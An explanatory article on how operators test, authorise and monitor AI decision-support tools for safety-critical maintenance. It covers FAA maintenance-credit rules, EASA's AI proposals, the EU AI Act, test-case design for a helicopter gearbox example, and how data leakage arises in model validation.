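# Acceptance testing and post-deployment monitoring of AI decision support in safety-critical maintenance

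## What does AI decision support do in safety-critical maintenance?

AI decision support in maintenance is software that analyses a machine's sensor readings, photographs or written records to inform or recommend a maintenance action, while a qualified person makes the decision. Airlines, railways, power companies and armed forces have reason to want it for equipment whose failure can kill people. Before relying on such a system, an operator should run its own acceptance test to check, against criteria it set beforehand, whether the system is fit for its intended use on the operator's fleet. The operator then has to keep monitoring the system in service, because fleets, sensors and software change, and a system that passed one year may no longer be fit for use the next.

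In conventional maintenance, technicians inspect equipment after a set number of hours, flights or months. Aviation owes part of its safety record to this method, but it also wastes effort. *Regulatory pathways to certifiable condition based maintenance solutions in aviation* (Meissner, Pohya and colleagues, 2025) puts maintenance at up to 20% of an operator's direct operating cost and notes that most scheduled preventive tasks end without any repair. If data could show which brake or pump needs attention, many inspections would be unnecessary. This idea is older than the current interest in AI. Helicopter operators have long used health and usage monitoring systems (HUMS), which use sensors and software to track vibration and usage and reveal developing faults. Many of these systems compare readings with fixed limits and contain no AI, but their users face the same problem of deciding whether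 to believe them.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI applications by how much the machine does. At the two lowest levels, as Meissner and colleagues summarise them, the system helps people gather and analyse data (level 1A) or make a decision (level 1B). Decision support refers to these two levels. From level 2A upwards, the system also carries out actions.

### One alert, from sensor to release

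In an airliner's landing gear, for example, a sensor measures how much wear a brake has left. If the sensor sticks, or cannot detect the kind of damage that is developing, no later step can recover the missing information.

The aircraft then has to transmit the reading. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Operational Authorization of Integrated Aircraft Health Management Systems* (2022) calls for the manufacturer to set minimum sampling rates and consider how long an interruption the analysis can tolerate. Some aircraft store readings during an outage and send them later. If data are missing altogether, technicians may have to return to the manual task. An outage is dangerous when nobody notices it, because the alert list can be empty whether the brake is healthy or its data have stopped arriving. The FAA therefore asks the operator to explain how its staff will learn of both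 alerts and missing parts of the monitoring chain.

On the ground, mostly ordinary commercial computers process the data, and a model estimates the brake's condition from the readings. A simple model extrapolates the wear, while a machine-learning model can combine weaker signs. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How AI is already changing commercial aviation* gives the example of a gradual change in hydraulic pressure that would trigger nothing on its own but suggests an inspection when compared with the history of similar aircraft. Such a model may fail because its training data came from aircraft with different routes, climates or parts. It may also become unreliable after testing because of drift, a change over time in the input data or in the relation between the data and real faults.

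An alert level is the value at which the estimate triggers an alert. In the FAA's example, the manufacturer sets the brake's level at 2% of wear remaining, but an operator chooses to remove the brake at 5% to avoid a more expensive repair. Anyone who later counts good and bad alerts needs to know which level triggered each one, because a brake removed at 5% can be within the manufacturer's limits and still be a correct removal by the operator's standard.

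An analyst at the operator or a supplier then reviews the alert and dismisses it, waits for more flights or requests work on the aircraft. Waiting uses up lead time, the interval between a correct alert and the moment by which action must be complete. The technician who receives the job may find nothing visibly wrong, which the FAA anticipates when it says that maintenance paperwork may need revision. The technician can follow the recommendation or override it, and either choice can be wrong. An override is a recorded decision by a qualified person to reject or materially change the system's recommendation. In Aviation Week's *Airlines Mull AI’s Potential, Limits For MRO* (MRO is maintenance, repair and overhaul), Ryan Kee of the US airline CommuteAir worries about staff who always get an answer from a tool but lack the knowledge to see why it gave that answer.

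The repair can also go wrong if someone uses the wrong procedure or installs a part that does not belong on a monitored aircraft. After the repair, an authorised person releases the aircraft to service. Under the FAA's guidance, monitoring data cannot substitute for a required inspection item, which is a check on critical work that must be made by someone other than the person who did the work. The guidance allows the data to be used in a return-to-service test only where the manufacturer's maintenance instructions provide for it.

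The brake goes to a workshop, whose strip report is often the best available evidence of the brake's real condition, or ground truth. Without that report, nobody can tell whether the alert was right. Sometimes testing does not confirm the reported fault, and the workshop records "no fault found". This suggests a false alarm but does not prove one, because an intermittent fault may not appear during a workshop test.

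An acceptance test of the model alone would examine only one step in this chain. *Utilizing Integrated Vehicle Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit* (2025), from the standards body SAE International, covers the entire process, on board and on the ground, throughout its life cycle.

### Four kinds of system

Fault-detection systems check for signs that a fault has begun. A current example is FleetLife, from the French aerospace manufacturer Safran. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Safran launches FleetLife predictive maintenance service for aircraft*, Safran spent two years developing and testing it on more than 600,000 flights by ten airlines. Two French airlines, French Bee and Air Caraïbes, have chosen it for the landing gear of their 13 Airbus A350s. Safran's own specialists will monitor the landing gear and send recommendations to the airlines. Safran cited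 operational benefits but published no figures for delays or downtime.

Other systems try to predict remaining useful life, the time or number of cycles until a component no longer meets its requirement. Engine forecasting at GE Aerospace, the American engine maker, comes close to this. Its staff told Rediff that they follow how airlines operate their engines and order parts before an engine reaches the workshop, which shortens the work by about five days. The forecasts could save this time even if they were well off about when a given blade will wear out, and Rediff's report contains no comparison of predicted with actual condition.

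A clearer example in image inspection is GE Aerospace's Blade Inspection Tool. Technicians photograph the turbine blades inside an engine, and the software guides them in choosing which images to review. GE Aerospace (2025) says that the tool halves inspection time and improves accuracy compared with a standard borescope inspection, in which a technician looks into the engine through a thin optical probe. The technician still judges the blade, but the software influences which images they look at, and they will miss a crack that appears only in images they never open. Meissner and colleagues classify highlighting information while preserving the original as a moderate form of automation, and showing people only a selection as a high one. An operator testing an image tool would want to know whether it highlights images or selects them.

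Troubleshooting assistants built on language models work from the text of pilots' fault reports, repair records and manuals. Lott and Byrd (2025), in *Southwest Airlines realizes the Power of historic data and digital maintenance*, describe tools that the software company AIXI supplies to Southwest. The tools build on a program, in production since 2022, that assigns standard codes to free-text log entries. Another tool lists earlier repairs for a reported defect and estimates how often each one was the final fix. Lott and Byrd claim an accuracy of 95% and above for the coding of log entries, but they give no overall success rate for the suggested repairs.

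All the performance claims in these four examples come from the companies that sell the systems, in the Southwest case together with the customer. GE Aerospace's statement that AI makes it 60% faster to identify preventive maintenance also comes from the seller. The claims may well be true, but they mostly concern speed. None of the published accounts gives a rate of missed faults or false alarms, which an operator needs before it relies on an alert.

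Most evidence from outside the vendors concerns text-based tools, and it is more modest. In *A Compliance-Preserving Retrieval System for Aircraft MRO Task Search*, Jo (2026) had ten licensed technicians at a Korean airline search for maintenance tasks in a manual. A language model ranked the candidate tasks but wrote no procedures, because technicians must read the certified manual itself. The right task appeared among the first ten results in 179 of 197 searches (90.9%). Searches took 18 seconds on average, compared with the technicians' own estimate of more than six minutes by the usual method. The test was easier than real troubleshooting because participants received the official task title and put it into their own words, whereas a technician at the gate starts from a symptom. Even so, the system made errors with workplace shorthand such as "l2 ceiling pnl remove" and, in a separate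 test, with synthetic queries over tasks with nearly identical titles.

Dela Peña (2026) tested an older kind of text classifier, not a language model, on sorting cases from line maintenance, the work done between flights. It ranked the correct answer first in 50.9% of test cases and among its top three in 68.3%, and it tended to do worse when moved to other maintenance stations. The task differs from those the vendors report on, so these results do not contradict the vendors' numbers. But they show that a high accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the system had to get right and where it was tested.

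### Missed detections and false alarms

A system that raises alerts can make two basic kinds of error. A missed detection is a real fault, within the system's intended scope, that the system did not flag in time. An alert that arrives after the last chance to act counts as a missed detection because it has the same effect as no alert. A false alarm is an alert on a component that has no fault. If a system measures only brake wear, a leaking hydraulic line is outside its scope and does not count as a missed detection, but the operator should know that the system does not cover it.

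A missed detection can have much worse consequences than a false alarm because it can lead to a failure in flight. A false alarm usually causes a delay, some hours of labour and the testing of a working part, and after enough of them technicians may stop taking alerts seriously. Lowering the alert threshold generally reduces missed detections but increases false alarms. The right threshold depends on measures that the operator has to choose for each use.

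False alarms can also introduce real faults, because a technician who removes a sound component may damage a connector, leave a fastener loose or fit a defective replacement. Lott and Byrd report that, for one defect in Southwest's records, the part that technicians replaced 62.88% of the time had a final-fix rate of only 16.46%. The replacements that did not fix the defect were not all needless, since a part can be worn while a second fault is also present. But a model that simply learned the most frequent repair from such records would recommend replacing a part that usually does not solve the problem.

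### Extra advice and replaced tasks

The consequences of a missed detection also depend on whether scheduled inspections continue. Many systems supplement scheduled maintenance, so the next inspection may still find a fault that the software misses. Meissner and colleagues find that current uses in aviation are mostly of this kind, in that they concern non-critical systems or add tasks that were never in the traditional schedule. The FAA does not require authorisation for such self-imposed tasks as long as they do not affect airworthiness.

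An operator that wants to drop or postpone an inspection because the data look good needs maintenance credit, which is approval to let a monitoring system's output replace or change an established maintenance task. A technician might then confirm from the data that a system works instead of opening the aircraft and testing it. Regulators ask for much more evidence for these uses than for those without credit, because the later inspection that could have caught the software's mistake may no longer take place. One aircraft can carry outputs of both kinds, so the FAA wants staff to know whether they are using a system for credit.

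### Who does what, and in which order

In aviation, the manufacturer that holds the design approval determines how critical the monitored equipment is, what the data must look like and how much of it may be missing. The supplier that builds the model or runs the analysis may be the manufacturer itself, as with Safran's landing gear, or a software firm such as AIXI. The operator decides what to use the output for. It may contract out the whole monitoring programme, but the FAA still holds it responsible for the result. European rules are similar. Meissner and colleagues explain that an owner may hand maintenance to an approved organisation but must still keep the aircraft airworthy. The technician examines the equipment and does the work, and needs the proper certificate to judge from monitoring data that an aircraft is fit to fly. The regulator approves the design and authorises the operator's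 programme, but does not do the operator's testing.

An operator cannot easily exercise responsibility without access to the data. The FAA therefore says the manufacturer should give the operator a way to read all measured data in ordinary engineering units. An operator buying from a software firm would be wise to put the same condition in the contract.

The evidence builds up in this order:

| When | Stage | Who leads | What it establishes |
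|---|---|---|---|
| Before delivery | Developer validation | Manufacturer or supplier | The system meets its specification on the developer's data |
| Before reliance | Acceptance test | Operator | The system is fit for its intended use on this fleet |
| Throughout use | Monitoring | Operator, with supplier and workshops | Alerts, overrides and real faults still match what the test led the operator to expect |
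| After a relevant change | Revalidation | Operator, with the developer | The acceptance evidence still holds, or new evidence replaces it |

Developer validation cannot replace the acceptance test, because the developer's data may reflect different aircraft and working habits. The operator can add seeded cases, which have known answers, to a test or controlled exercise to check the system or its users. These cases can include faults too rare to wait for. The operator can also use shadow operation, in which the system runs on live data but its output does not affect maintenance decisions. This exposes the system to the missing data and odd readings of ordinary service.

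Revalidation means producing all or part of the acceptance evidence again after a change, then resuming monitoring. A new model version is an obvious reason to revalidate, but changes to the aircraft can also be a reason, even if the model stays the same. The FAA requires operators that seek credit to have a procedure for analysing the impact of changes to the monitored fleet.

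## What evidence do regulators require before a maintenance decision may rest on it?

The more a maintenance decision depends on the monitoring system alone, the more evidence regulators want. The FAA has had a written procedure since 2022 for U.S. operators that want maintenance credit. Europe has no binding AI-specific rules for maintenance yet, although EASA has published proposals.

### The American route to maintenance credit

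FAA Advisory Circular 43-218, the source of the brake example, sets out the American procedure. The agency last updated it in December 2025, making only editorial changes. The circular is not legally binding. Operators may propose another way to meet the regulations, but those who choose the FAA's way should follow it in all important respects. The circular contains nothing specific to AI, so the same procedure applies to a neural network and to a fixed pressure limit.

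An operator makes an airworthiness determination when it uses a monitoring system as the sole source for deciding whether part of an aircraft is in a condition for safe operation. For example, a technician might read a tyre's pressure from data the aircraft transmitted and never check it with a gauge. If the transmitted value is wrong, nothing else in that task will reveal the mistake.

Two approvals are required before an operator can base maintenance decisions on a monitoring system. The system needs a design approval, which the FAA calls certification for credit, and the operator needs an authorisation for its own programme. An airline cannot get the authorisation for a system without design approval, even if the system did well in the airline's own trials. An airline that buys an aircraft with an approved system still needs its own authorisation to use the data for credit.

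Design approval starts with how critical the monitored equipment is, which depends on what would happen if it failed. Some uses count as critical automatically because the monitoring fulfils a regulatory requirement, such as an airworthiness directive (an order to correct an unsafe condition) or the engine monitoring that twin-engine airliners need for long routes far from an airport. Criticality affects every later step, including how often data must arrive and how well the operator must protect them. The FAA also wants the equipment on the ground to be as accurate and dependable as the rest of the chain, which matters for AI in particular because the model often runs there.

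The design approval holder, usually the manufacturer, has to supply documents that the operator includes in its application. They cover:

- the intended function of the monitoring and the end use of its data
- the required transfer speed, sampling rate and permissible delay
- data security
- the analysis methods and the minimum performance of the computers that run them
- instructions for maintaining the monitoring system itself
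- the conditions under which the aircraft may fly when the monitoring system is partly or wholly out of order
- a method of accounting for missing data.

The operator's authorisation is called D302, after its paragraph in the operations specifications, which set out what the FAA allows an airline to do. The operator must notify its FAA office at least 90 days before using the system for credit. This period is for the office to consult the FAA's certification and maintenance specialists, not for a trial of the system. In its application, the operator identifies the fleet, the equipment it will monitor and what it will use the data for. It can choose to use only some of the system's functions. Its manuals must allow alerts to trigger maintenance and allow staff to judge airworthiness from the data. If only some of its aircraft have the monitoring system, the operator may also need to track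 or segregate parts that fit both equipped and unequipped aircraft.

Technicians may have to go back to the manual task on an aircraft whose data are missing. Gaps across many aircraft, even small ones, also weaken an airline's justification for an inspection interval it lengthened based on pooled data. The FAA therefore expects the operator to compare the gaps with the amount of missing data the manufacturer allows. Airlines normally consult an aircraft's minimum equipment list to decide whether it may fly with something broken, but the list does not cover computers on the ground, so the operator needs its own procedure for server failures.

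An operator remains responsible for a programme that it contracts out, so the contract should also provide for inspections and investigations. Data behind an airworthiness determination must be available to the FAA and to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, and the operator should have a procedure for protecting the data after an accident. An airline would struggle to provide or protect the data if its supplier kept the only copy or would not say how it processed the readings.

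The FAA's exemption for self-imposed tasks can cover work specific to one operator or environment, as long as it does not affect airworthiness. For example, an airline that flies to dusty airports could use a model to prompt extra filter cleaning, provided that its approved filter maintenance stayed the same. The exemption does not cover lengthening the intervals in an approved maintenance programme, which requires a system with design approval for credit. An airline could also lose the exemption without changing the software. If technicians start skipping a manual check because the screen shows no alert, the system has become the sole source for that decision, regardless of how its use is documented.

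The FAA leaves performance standards to the design approval holder and asks the operator to show that it follows them. It does not set a minimum detection rate, a maximum number of false alarms or a required number of test cases. An airline can therefore hold D302 authorization without knowing how often the model misses faults on its own routes, which an acceptance test should measure.

### Evidence in proportion to the consequences

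Helicopter operators could seek maintenance credit for health and usage monitoring systems (HUMS) long before 2022. The FAA's certification guidance for large helicopters, AC 29-2C, has a section on these systems, most of which contain no AI. Applicants first assess how severe the outcome could be if the HUMS gave a wrong answer and the operator acted on it, tracing the error from the sensor through the ground software to the maintenance action. That severity determines how dependable the hardware and software must be and what counts as proof.

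Direct evidence comes from real faults that either developed in service while the HUMS was recording or were planted by engineers in a gearbox on a test rig. Indirect evidence comes from analysis or from experience with similar equipment. The more serious the possible outcome, the harder it is to obtain credit on indirect evidence. But serious gearbox faults are rare and planting them is expensive, so applicants have the least direct evidence for the cases that most require it. An independent check that continues in service can reduce the evidence required.

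SAE International's 2025 recommended practice on airworthiness credit, ARP7122, applies the end-to-end approach to whole vehicles. ARP5987, the older SAE practice listed in the FAA's circular, covers only propulsion. ARP7122 is an industry document, so following it does not replace a regulator's approval.

Regulators of nuclear plants and railways make a similar distinction between adding a check and removing one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's maintenance rule requires plant owners to monitor the performance or condition of important equipment against goals they set themselves, in proportion to the equipment's importance for safety. An owner can therefore add an AI model to its monitoring without anything like a D302. But a plant's licence also prescribes certain tests, and the owner must have the licence amended to drop one. The Federal Railroad Administration prescribes visual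 inspections of track at set intervals. A railway that wants to replace some of them with automated inspection needs a waiver, which the law permits only if it is in the public interest and consistent with railway safety. The rail waiver is closer to maintenance credit than the nuclear rule is, because the nuclear rule gives the operator more freedom in choosing a method.

### What EASA has proposed

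EASA is preparing its AI rules in two steps. It published the first, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, in November 2025. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) describes it as the agency's first regulatory proposal on AI, intended to prepare for requirements on AI that assists people or works in a team with them. The proposal's general specifications could apply in any part of aviation. A second proposal is supposed to fit them into each domain's existing rules.

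Most of the effect on maintenance will come from that second step. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the work, lists the continuing airworthiness regulation among the laws that EASA intends to amend. It also lists maintenance organisations and the organisations that manage airworthiness for operators among those affected. Until the amendments exist, NPA 2025-07 does not change what an airline must do before it uses a fault-detection model.

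The proposal, which EASA described to the training publisher Halldale for *Navigating the Runway*, shows what kind of evidence the agency is likely to want. An organisation would have to define the operational domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is supposed to work, and ensure that its training, validation and test data represent those conditions. For a brake-wear model, the domain might include the aircraft type, the brake's part number and the range of temperatures and runway lengths on the airline's routes. The data sets would have to be independent of one another, because a model trained on the test cases can score well on them even if it performs poorly on new ones. Once the system is in use, the organisation would track measurable performance indicators and keep records. EASA would not allow a certified system to keep learning during operation, and would initially limit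 how critical an AI system's function could be.

In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that the evidence should be proportionate to the safety risk and to how much people rely on the system. It suggests that AI tools in approved organisations "may not require qualification", a formal demonstration that a tool is fit for a safety-related use, if someone fully and independently verifies their output. Tools that people rely on without such verification should, it says, be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

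Many suppliers of maintenance software would like to be exempt under this filter, but whether having a technician in the process is enough depends on what the technician verifies. Suppose an image tool marks possible cracks in turbine blades. If the technician examines every image, they can still catch the tool's mistakes, although they may not judge independently after seeing its answer. If the technician opens only the marked images, nobody verifies the tool's decision that the others are clean. The same problem arises with any fault detector when technicians investigate only its alerts. Full verification would mean also inspecting the equipment that did not trigger an alert, which would cancel much of the work saved. On this reading, most fault detectors that reduce inspection work would need qualification, while a search tool that leads a technician to a certified manual page might not.

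EASA also gives authorities a list of questions to ask applicants, and operators could usefully ask their suppliers the same questions. The list includes what the system should not be used for, whether the validation covers abnormal conditions and edge cases, and whether the expected human role is realistic. EASA adds that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

Alongside the rulemaking, EASA publishes a Concept Paper, technical guidance that it revises as its thinking develops. In June 2026 it released Proposed Issue 03 (EASA, 2026), which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that act with little or no human involvement. For decision support, the more interesting changes concern how an applicant could earn approval. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the paper's opening chapters, reports that EASA would accept service experience from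 "shadow operations". The post also describes a "net safety benefit", under which EASA could lower the required level of assurance by one step if an applicant shows that its AI makes operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. A maintenance supplier might claim this benefit if its model finds faults that inspections miss, but it would need much better evidence than the claims about speed that suppliers now publish.

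All of this is still in draft. EASA and its industry partners describe the second NPA as a task for 2026, but EASA's public list of consultations did not include it that autumn, and the agency's September conference paper mentions only the first NPA. A related aviation industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is due at the end of 2026, according to ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), workshop slides from a project on Linux in safety applications.

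| Document | What it covers | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 02 | Guidance on machine learning that assists or cooperates with people | Published March 2024; not binding |
| NPA 2025-07 | General specifications for trustworthy AI | Proposal; comments closed 10 March 2026 |
| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03 | Further AI techniques and advanced automation | Draft; comments closed 12 August 2026 |
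| Second NPA | Changes to the rules for each aviation domain | Not on EASA's consultation list |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Industry standard for AI in aviation | Publication planned for end of 2026 |

### How the EU AI Act reaches aviation

EASA's timetable also matters because of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. In most sectors, the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply directly to the companies that supply and use them. For aviation, EASA explains that Article 108 instead amends the EU's basic aviation regulation, so that the authorities that write aviation rules on AI safety components must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These include requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to them. Once the aviation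 rules exist, an airline would therefore meet the Act's requirements by following those rules, under the supervision of aviation authorities.

The Act treats railway equipment in a similarly indirect way. A power company could face the duties directly, because the Act lists safety components in the supply of electricity as a high-risk use. In every sector, much depends on the term "safety component", which the Act defines as a component that has a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. A model that replaces a brake inspection seems to fit the second half of this definition, but it is much less clear that a tool for searching repair records does.

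According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety legislation. Neither date will by itself impose these duties on an airline's monitoring model, because in aviation they have to come through amended aviation rules.

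### Do the existing rules suffice?

European regulators say existing rules are not enough for machine learning. Engineers usually verify conventional software by tracing each function back to a written requirement. EASA argues that this does not work well for a model whose behaviour comes from training data, and that users may trust such a model too much or too little. The UK CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* states that current certification specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover the subject. A special condition is an additional requirement for a design feature that the normal specifications were not written to cover. The aviation standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE also published a joint statement of concerns about AI in safety-related systems in 2021, ELISA notes.

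In Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, the regulatory affairs team at CAE, a Canadian company that makes flight simulators and trains pilots, supports a new framework. The team likes that EASA's proposal sets high-level requirements that do not depend on a particular technology, and stresses that the risk assessment has to cover both ordinary failures and hazards specific to AI. However, CAE is not a neutral source, because the article lists it in the group that helped to develop the proposal, along with Boeing, Thales, Amazon and the FAA.

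The European Cockpit Association (ECA) represents pilots, who may fly aircraft after others have relied on an AI model to sign off repairs. It told Halldale that AI systems, including those in maintenance, must meet the same standards as any other aviation system, and that the AI label does not justify accepting less control or understanding. It considers "black box" systems, whose processing nobody can follow, unsuitable for these uses. It also warns against a framework that people could read as giving AI systems operational authority.

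EASA and the ECA agree on much, including human oversight and continuous monitoring, but they differ over whether anyone may approve a model that engineers cannot fully trace. According to mefby, EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learning system. It would have the applicant declare the conditions in which the system works and manage the remaining uncertainty within them. If the ECA's position means people must be able to follow each step of the processing, it would exclude many neural networks, even if they detected more faults than present inspections do. If it means investigators must be able to reconstruct which data the system received and why it raised an alert, EASA's proposals may come close to satisfying it.

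For maintenance decision support, the FAA's procedure settles who needs approval, who is responsible and what happens when data are missing, and these rules work as well for AI as for older systems. But the critics seem to be right that the procedure does not explain how to show that a model's training data represent the aircraft on which an airline will use it. An American manufacturer has to agree on a method with the FAA during design approval, and a European operator has only draft guidance.

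## How is an acceptance test built from realistic cases?

Before looking for test cases, an operator has to write down what the system is for and the conditions in which it has to work. Suppose a helicopter operator is considering a system that warns of damaged bearings in the main gearbox. (The example and its figures are invented.) According to the written intended use, the system alerts analysts when vibration and oil-debris readings point to spalling, the flaking of metal from a bearing's surface. It covers the mast bearing and the epicyclic bearing, and the alert must come at least 25 flight hours before the gearbox has to be removed. Gear teeth and the tail rotor gearbox are outside the scope, and existing inspections continue.

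Specifying what the system diagnoses settles some scoring disputes in advance. *Machine Learning Requirements for the Airworthiness of Structural Health Monitoring Systems* (El Mir, King and colleagues, 2023) divides diagnosis into five questions: whether there is damage, where it is, how far it extends, what type it is and how severe it is. The example system answers only the first two. The operator needs to decide before the test how to score an alert that places the damage in the mast bearing if the workshop then finds spalling in the epicyclic bearing. Counting it as a correct alert with a wrong location seems reasonable, because the gearbox has to come off either way.

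### From operating conditions to cases

The operator then lists the conditions that could affect the result.

| Condition | Values in the example |
|---|---|
| Gearbox variant | A, B |
| Age | New, mid-life, near overhaul |
| Environment | Offshore, inland |
| Fault type | Mast bearing spalling, epicyclic bearing spalling |
| Severity | Early, moderate, advanced |
| Data quality | Complete, partly missing, wrong |

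Taking one value from each row gives 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 216 possible fault cases, and no operator has that many damaged gearboxes. Software testers often deal with this problem by covering pairs of conditions. Twelve well-chosen cases can include every pair in this table, such as early damage in a gearbox near overhaul, at least once. The operator would add cases where its engineers expect trouble or where a missed detection would be most dangerous. Twelve cases are far too few to estimate how often the system errs, but they may reveal that it fails completely in some condition. If the operator cannot find a case for an important combination, it should show the gap in the table and not rely on the system for that combination.

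EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* lists the completeness and representativeness of test data among the main challenges of machine learning. Test data are complete if they include all relevant conditions, and representative if those conditions appear in realistic proportions. These aims conflict because a complete set contains many faults, while nearly all gearboxes in service are healthy. The easiest solution is to keep two test sets, one with many faults and difficult conditions and one with the fleet's usual mix of conditions.

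A single overall score can also hide a poor result on the operator's own equipment. In *CAMB*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested language models on thousands of multiple-choice questions about aircraft maintenance. The best model answered 68.87% correctly overall, but its score was 82.45% on the mechanical systems of the Airbus A320 and only 54.39% on the Hawker 800XP, a business jet.

### Where the cases come from

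| Source | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Past failures | Whether the system would have flagged faults that developed in service | Its response to faults the fleet has never had |
| Healthy components | How often it raises false alarms in ordinary use | Whether it detects faults |
| Workshop strip reports | The real condition of a part at removal | When the damage began |
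| Near misses | Whether it would have beaten the check that caught the fault | Its response to faults that every check missed |
| Deliberately damaged parts | Its response to damage of known size and position | How it copes with natural damage on a flying aircraft |
| Simulation | Its response to rare combinations and many small variations | Effects that the simulator's builders left out |
| Expert-written scenarios | How it handles unclear requests and situations without good records | How often such situations arise |

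Past failures are the most convincing test cases and usually the scarcest. *Intelligent Management of Helicopter HUMS Data* (Azzam and Harrison, 1999), a study for the UK CAA, applied machine learning to the metal content of oil samples from helicopter gearboxes. One method looked for unusual samples without any knowledge of faults. It first picked out two gearboxes, one of which had suffered spalling of the mast bearing, while the other had no recorded problems. After the researchers refined the processing, it picked out two more. A strip report on one revealed spalling of an epicyclic bearing. The only evidence about the other was a high rate of oil sampling, which suggested that engineers had been worried about it. The CAA observed in the foreword that a shortage of failure examples would probably always limit methods that have to learn from them, and acceptance tests face the same shortage.

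Near misses can provide more test cases. A magnetic chip detector, which catches metal particles in the oil, had already indicated the fault in the spalled mast bearing. An operator can replay the data from before that indication to check whether a new system would have raised an alert sooner.

Faults planted on a test rig are the cleanest seeded cases because engineers know exactly where the damage is. They also count as direct evidence for HUMS credit. But a machined notch may not grow or vibrate like natural spalling, and a rig lacks the rest of the helicopter. El Mir and colleagues see a similar weakness in research on monitoring aircraft structures, where developers still need to validate systems on physical structures that are not oversimplified.

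Simulated cases are even cheaper to produce. In *IndustryAssetEQA* (2026), a collection of questions about industrial machines, 4,842 of the 13,241 episodes come from C-MAPSS, a well-known simulation of turbofan engines. A model could do well on these episodes by learning patterns that exist in the simulator but not in real engines, so simulated cases are more useful for finding weaknesses than for proving that a system works.

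Expert-written scenarios suit systems that answer questions, because old records rarely contain both a question and its ideal answer. Patel, Zhou and colleagues (2025) worked with reliability engineers for 18 months to write the 141 scenarios in *AssetOpsBench*, which cover data-centre cooling equipment. When a panel of experts rated the realism of 25 of them, a single expert's rating had a reliability of only 0.23 (1 is perfect), but the panel's average had a reliability of 0.88. Letting one senior engineer write and approve all the scenarios would therefore be a mistake.

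### Settling the true condition

A strip report records a bearing's condition on the day the workshop opened the gearbox. If the system raised an alert 150 flight hours earlier, nobody may know whether spalling had begun by then. One solution is to treat the bearing's condition between the last clean inspection and the strip as uncertain, and not to count an alert in that period as false. The operator can still require an alert early enough to act on.

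The label "healthy" can also be wrong, since it often means that nobody looked for damage. Workshops tend to examine a gearbox more closely if it arrives with an alert, so they find more damage in the gearboxes the system flagged and miss some in the others. An operator can reduce this bias by having the workshop examine a sample of gearboxes without alerts just as closely, for instance when they come in for overhaul.

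Gaps in maintenance records cause similar errors. *IndustryAssetEQA* bases its expert-approved answers on a closed-world assumption, which treats anything absent from the evidence as not having happened. This is convenient for a benchmark but risky with real records. When Azzam and Harrison analysed vibration data from 23 Super Puma helicopters, one helicopter's results suggested maintenance that nobody had entered in the monitoring database. A line engineer then told them that the helicopter's data acquisition unit had been replaced. A tester who assumed the records were complete might have attributed the change in the data to a mechanical fault or a false alarm.

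Expert opinion cannot settle every doubtful case, as two benchmarks from IBM researchers illustrate. *FailureSensorIQ* (Constantinides, Patel and colleagues, 2025) contains questions, written from tables in international standards, about which sensor readings reveal which failures. Three experts averaged 60.20% on a selection of these questions. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) contains questions about which maintenance action fits an alarm on building equipment such as boilers and chillers, and nine practitioners averaged 45.0%. De Silva and colleagues take the low score as a sign that the questions require specialist knowledge, but it may also mean that some of the official answers are debatable. If qualified technicians keep missing a question in an acceptance test, the operator should check the answer against the manual before concluding that the technicians are wrong.

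For cases that remain doubtful, two reviewers can judge the evidence separately, without seeing whether the system raised an alert. A third person reviews their disagreements, and any case that is still unclear stays in the test as "unresolved". The operator then calculates the results twice, counting every unresolved case first as healthy and then as faulty. If 20 alerts include 12 confirmed faults, 3 healthy gearboxes and 5 unresolved cases, between 60% and 85% of the alerts were correct. If the system would pass at one end of this range and fail at the other, the operator needs better evidence about the five unresolved cases.

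### Data leakage

Data leakage occurs when information about the test cases reaches the model during development. In maintenance, it often happens because one machine produces many similar records. A gearbox may produce a record on every flight, and all its records come from the same sensor mounting and airframe, with similar background vibration.

Suppose a developer shuffles the records of all gearboxes and uses 80% of them for training and 20% for testing. Even if a gearbox has only five records, the chance that none of them lands in the training set is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, so nearly every gearbox in the test set is also in the training set. If gearbox 7 had a spalled bearing, the training set contains many of its records with the label "spalled". From these, the model may learn to recognize spalling or just to recognize gearbox 7. Either is enough to label the test records from gearbox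 7 correctly, but only the first helps in service, when a bearing spalls in a gearbox that was not in the training data.

Azzam and Harrison trained a regression model and a neural network on labelled oil samples, but they seem to have tested them on the same faults they used for training. They had 133 samples from ten gearboxes. Eight samples were related to the mast bearing fault and nine to the epicyclic bearing fault. They used about half the samples of each kind for training. The models then correctly identified all the normal and epicyclic samples and 75% of the mast bearing samples. But each fault's samples appear to come from a single gearbox. If so, the test contained only two faults, and samples of both were in the training data. The same doubt applies to the finding that the models could have detected the mast bearing fault 170 hours before the chip detector, because an operator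 in service would not have had labelled samples of that fault to train the model.

Splitting by aircraft prevents this kind of leakage, because all records from one aircraft go either to training or to testing. Gearboxes sometimes move between helicopters, so the operator should also track serial numbers and keep any two aircraft that shared a gearbox in the same set. The data must also be split by date. Otherwise, a model may train on data from after a sensor upgrade or oil change and then predict events from before it, which is impossible in service. Any averages or limits used to prepare the data must come from the training period alone.

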